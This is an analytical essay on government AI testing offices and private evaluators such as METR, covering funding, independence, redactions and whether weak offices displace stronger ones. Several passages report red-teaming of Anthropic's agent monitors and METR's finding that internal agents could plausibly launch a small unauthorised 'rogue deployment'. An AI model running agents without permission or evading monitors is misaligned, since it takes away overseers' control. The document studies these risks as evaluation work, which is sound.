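The biggest difference between the older watchdogs and AI offices is how much time they have to grow. The DPC issued its record fine five years after gaining its new powers, in a case about transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States that campaigners had been fighting over since 2013. The delay was bad for Facebook's users, but the issue had changed little by the time the DPC ruled. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, models' cyber abilities would double 12 or 13 times in five years, though that pace may not last. An AI office that grew as slowly as the DPC would spend those years learning to test models that their developers had already replaced.

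## Do hollow offices delay or displace real capacity?

Ireland's privacy regulator began weak and grew. A weak AI office might instead cause displacement, meaning that the government gets a capable office later, or is less likely to get one at all, than if it had founded none.

A weak office delays or displaces real capacity only if a capable one would arrive sooner with no office in place. Being worse than a strong office isn't evidence of displacement. CAISI is a case of displacement only if the United States would get a capable testing centre sooner had the Commerce Department founded nothing in 2023.

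A weak office can delay the decision to build a capable one but shorten the time needed to build it. Suppose a country without an office has a 20% chance each year of deciding to build a capable one, and then needs three years to hire people and learn the work. On average it waits five years for the decision and eight years in all. If the country has a weak office instead, politicians become a little complacent and the yearly chance drops to 15%, but building takes only one year because the office already has some staff and contacts at the companies. The average wait for the decision rises to 6.7 years, but the total falls slightly, to 7.7. If complacency cuts the yearly chance to 10%, the total rises to 11 years.

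These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. People who fear displacement think a weak office makes politicians much less likely to act, while defenders of small offices think the head start is worth more.

### How a weak office could get in the way

Public pressure might ease because people who hear that a government institute tests AI models may not ask how many it tests or what happens when a model fails. This is the reassurance Edelman described.

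A weak federal office could also make it easier for Congress to override state AI laws. Members who want to override those laws have to offer something to members who don't, and a federal office lets them argue that the federal government has taken over the states' oversight work. If the override passes and the office stays weak, little will replace the state rules.

A hollow office could also do lasting damage to recruitment. Few engineers can test a frontier model well, and many of them know one another. An engineer who spends a year with too little computing power, producing results that officials ignore, will probably tell friends not to apply. A better-funded successor would then have to recruit from people who had heard those warnings.

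Political officials may get used to deciding alone. If the testers are too few or too slow to help in an emergency, a minister's advisers will act without them, and may come to like not having to wait for test results or explain why they went against them.

Finally, companies and governments may turn to private testers. Once those testers have the best staff and the companies' trust, a legislature has less reason to pay for public ones. Private testing has already grown a great deal in the United States.

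### What private evaluators do, and who pays

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. It measures what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research, and whether anyone would notice if they did something they shouldn't. METR's *Updates* page lists summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. CAISI has published no assessment devoted to a new American model since June 2026, so METR has told the American public more about these two models than the US government has.

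METR also works inside companies. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another staff member later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

Donors pay for most of this. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it extensive free access to their models. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AISI, and the EU's AI Office pays it a small sum to help assess the risk that people lose control of AI. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, nearly five times CAISI's funding for 2026 including the loan, though donors may spread their payments over several years.

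The companies decide what METR can see. In a trial in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

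METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses the terms of the companies' participation. The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the trial partway through without the public knowing, and each could remove its own non-public information from the report. METR pushed back on few of these removals because it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

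Other evaluators accept different limits. Google let one called AVERI test a Gemini model. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), security features in the hardware hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Hiding the questions keeps Google from training a model on them, which addresses an old problem in testing. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

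### The September dispute over whom to trust

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down and for leading companies to take in outside evaluators permanently. He named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

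The White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, which left open who would do the checking. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a race to become the approved evaluator. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk.

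METR was the main target. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. AI companies and safety officials pointed out that the AI research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well placed to test the models.

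The alternatives also had problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would mean showing them to their fiercest competitors. A former adviser to President Trump proposed John Carmack, a famous programmer. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, but its head of AI complained that many existing tests measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes insecure code.

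*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the most thorough case against METR. It argues that METR lacks independence, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors as Anthropic can dismiss METR. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Ties as close as some of these would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

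METR's published work counts against the idea that friendship has made it timid. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Gyges's point about authority is much harder to answer, because METR has no power over a company beyond criticising it in public.

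In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions companies' pledge to the White House to work with outside evaluators. It says evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decides who meets them.

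### What METR could establish at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's longest investigation inside a company, which tested whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal figures on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. The work took about 28 staff-weeks, a little over half of what the illustrative testing programme described earlier allowed for a single model.

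Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

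METR had access to the private version of an Anthropic document and concluded that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. No outsider could have found this discrepancy. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

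The difference between 1.97 and "not yet" two is small, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged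 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's reason has some merit, since anyone who worries about AI progress outrunning safety has grounds to keep methods for speeding it up from spreading. But Anthropic benefited from the secrecy and chose what to remove, and nobody neutral reviewed the choice. A year earlier, METR (2025) had judged the redactions in another Anthropic risk report justified on balance. This time it reached no such verdict, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

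Anthropic could also limit what METR itself learned. It could decline individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and did not try them. It warned that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

A public office with legal powers would have fixed some of these problems. It could have required the computing check and fined the company for refusing. It might not have published more of the evidence, because regulators also protect trade secrets, and CAISI already shares its results with developers in confidence. But an official with the power to act would have seen the evidence, and a court or parliamentary committee could perhaps have asked to see it too.

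Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity six weeks before the assessment appeared, argued for publishing the evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster AI could join the argument about standards. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators are good, because an evaluator that publishes only a verdict might have been careless or too friendly. Cotra adds that companies' current safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators would be more useful producing new evidence than auditing those claims. If Cotra is right, a legal duty to hire an auditor would achieve little until companies had to make more precise claims.

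### Assigning auditors instead of choosing them

Much of the distrust comes from companies choosing their own examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to those companies. The government would oversee the arrangement, much as it oversees the board that inspects the auditors of public companies' accounts.

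Neutral assignment removes an auditor's main reason to be lenient, because a company that can't choose its auditor can't withhold the next contract over a harsh report. Shared fees would also help new auditing firms start, which would make the field less dependent on a few groups whose members all know one another.

The weak point is that participation is opt-in, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers, insurers or a law make staying out expensive. The clearinghouse would also need its own experts to tell good auditors from bad ones. If Congress gave it CAISI's budget and a long list of firms to accredit, it could become another hollow office.

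Garcia and Siegel Singh base their case for private auditors on two Supreme Court cases, not on CAISI's weakness. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. In their view, these decisions make it harder for any federal agency to give neutral technical judgements, so private auditors could become the default even in a country with a well-funded testing centre.

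### The case for starting small

Defenders of small offices can point to four benefits. The simplest is that small offices can grow. A legislature finds it easier to double an existing budget than to agree on a new agency's name, department and powers, and the first staff can judge later applicants. A government that waits until it can afford the ideal office has to create the agency, fund it and hire its staff all at once, probably just after something has gone wrong.

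A small team also keeps expertise ready for a crisis, whereas a government without testers would first have to find some. CAISI and AISI, for example, assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 within a week of its release.

Agreements can outlast the people who negotiated them. CAISI's taskforce on national-security testing began under President Biden and was still growing under President Trump. A successor to CAISI could inherit its contacts, tested software, secure accounts and staff who know whom to call at each company. The successor might have to renegotiate the companies' voluntary agreements, but it would know which terms they had already accepted.

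The least obvious benefit of an office is that it makes shortages visible. When Jay Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for CAISI, as Roll Call reported, members of Congress could argue about that figure because it was for a specific office with defined duties. Journalists could count 36 people in the AI Office's safety unit only because the unit existed.

Supporters of a weak office can misuse this argument to excuse almost any shortage as a stage in growth. The argument is more convincing when the office has a date by which it should have grown.

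### Three offices, year by year

The table lists the three offices' resources and actions. None has published a consistent yearly count of technical staff, so each entry gives its own basis. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| Office and year | Money | Staff | Legal power over developers | Published evaluations | Decisions influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2023–24 | — | — | None | Joint test with AISI of an unreleased model | None known |
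| CAISI, 2025 | — | — | None | Chinese models, including DeepSeek's | Some firms avoided DeepSeek's models, according to Senator Budd |
| CAISI, 2026 | $10m, plus about $5m of a loan | Less than a third of AISI's | None | At least three, all on Chinese models | Little sign of any in the June order |
| AISI, 2023–24 | £100m for the founding taskforce | More than 150 in all (December 2024) | None | Joint test with CAISI | None known |
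| AISI, 2025 | — | — | None | Report on trends across more than 30 systems | None known |
| AISI, 2026 | £66m a year, with £120m more announced | More than 100 technical staff | None | Mythos, open-weight models, cheating, monitoring | Developers worked on flaws it found; the prime minister quoted its warning |
| AI Office, 2024 | €46.5m at founding | About 30 on the AI Act (December) | Not yet in force | None known | None known |
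| AI Office, 2025 | — | More than 125 in all | Informal contact only | None known | None known |
| AI Office, 2026 | — | 71 in its two main units (August) | From August: demand documents, test models, fine | None known | Developers had to answer its questions |

The AI Office is the best example of growth. The number of people working on the Act more than doubled in 20 months, even allowing for some difference in who was counted. But its powers grew on a date that legislators had set in the AI Act before the Office had many staff, so the Office's early work doesn't explain that increase.

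AISI is a weaker example than it looks because it was never short of money. It started with poor access to models, but good testers seem to have earned it better access without a new law.

CAISI's record is mixed. It has gained agreements with companies and can still do good technical work, but it has gained no legal power, and the proposed increase in its budget hadn't become law by July 2026. Its experts were ready for the crisis in June but made little difference to the outcome, and keeping them ready is useful only if someone is required to consult them.

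### Which fears have come true?

The most direct evidence concerns the growth of private testing. The White House prefers industry-led checking, METR has published assessments of American models while CAISI hasn't, and bills in Congress and a new California law give private auditors a formal role. But METR, then called ARC Evals, was already advising the US government on AI accountability in June 2023, five months before CAISI existed, so a weak CAISI can't have caused private testing to begin. CAISI's weakness may have left private testers more room to grow, but the UK's AISI is strong and helps to fund METR, so public and private testers can also grow together.

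There is also direct evidence that decisions have moved to political officials. People close to the president settled the June dispute over Anthropic's models, and CAISI staff have since been reporting informally to the White House, according to ABC News. It is much less clear that this is displacement, because without CAISI the same officials would have made the same decision with even less technical advice. A weak office would make things worse only if it made the decision look more expert than it was, and in June the government didn't claim to rely on CAISI's findings.

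Good people have left, including CAISI's director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Such departures may discourage others, but that is only a reasonable guess. NIST was worried about recruitment by March 2026, but high salaries at AI companies are enough to explain that, whatever CAISI's reputation. Some of those who leave stay in the field. The two who went from Brussels to London still test models for a government, and they might have gone straight to companies if there had been no public offices to train them.

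Members of Congress have proposed federal oversight in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The draft Great American AI Act combined $100 million for CAISI with a clause overriding those laws. But the draft proposed a much stronger CAISI, and it lost most of its Democratic support because of the clause. California and New York passed their AI laws while CAISI existed, so it hasn't yet displaced them. The risk of displacement would be greater if a later bill kept the clause and cut the funding.

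The evidence mostly contradicts the idea that weak offices quieten demands for stronger oversight, at least among people who follow the subject. Twenty-six organisations asked Congress to fund CAISI properly. British MPs praised AISI and, in the same report, listed the legal powers Britain lacks. Campaigners in Brussels have pressed the AI Office to move from asking questions to testing models. However, these are all organised groups, and Edelman's theory is about unorganised people. A survey experiment could test the theory by telling half the participants that a government office tests AI models and then asking all of them how much they want new laws.

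### The missing comparison

This evidence does not establish what would have happened without the offices. The ideal comparison would be a country much like the United States, with leading AI companies, a similar political system and equally worried voters, but no testing office. If that country built a capable office sooner than the United States did, displacement would look likely. No such country exists, because most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China.

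Comparing the United States with countries that have neither leading developers nor testing offices would be misleading. Governments that care about AI are more likely to set up an office and to strengthen it later, so countries with offices would probably end up with more capacity even if their first, weak offices had contributed nothing.

The closest comparison is an older case, Congress's closure of its Office of Technology Assessment. Congress did not then build something better, and its auditors took more than two decades to fill much of the gap. This suggests that having no office can also last a long time. But opponents of reviving the office now cite the auditors' work as a reason not to, so the case is also an example of displacement by a partial replacement.

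Changes of government make the three AI offices even harder to compare. CAISI passed from the Biden administration to the Trump administration in January 2025. Much of what has happened to it since, including the removal of Collin Burns after four days and the pause in publication, could reflect the new administration's priorities rather than the centre's small size. A larger CAISI might have received the same treatment, or more of it.

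AISI also went through a change of governing party, in 2024, and came out stronger. Its generous early funding may have protected it, since ministers rarely close an office that is visibly working. Or Labour may have agreed with the Conservatives about AI, in which case a much poorer institute would have survived too. One office began well funded under friendly governments and the other stayed small under a less friendly one, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from money and how much from politics.
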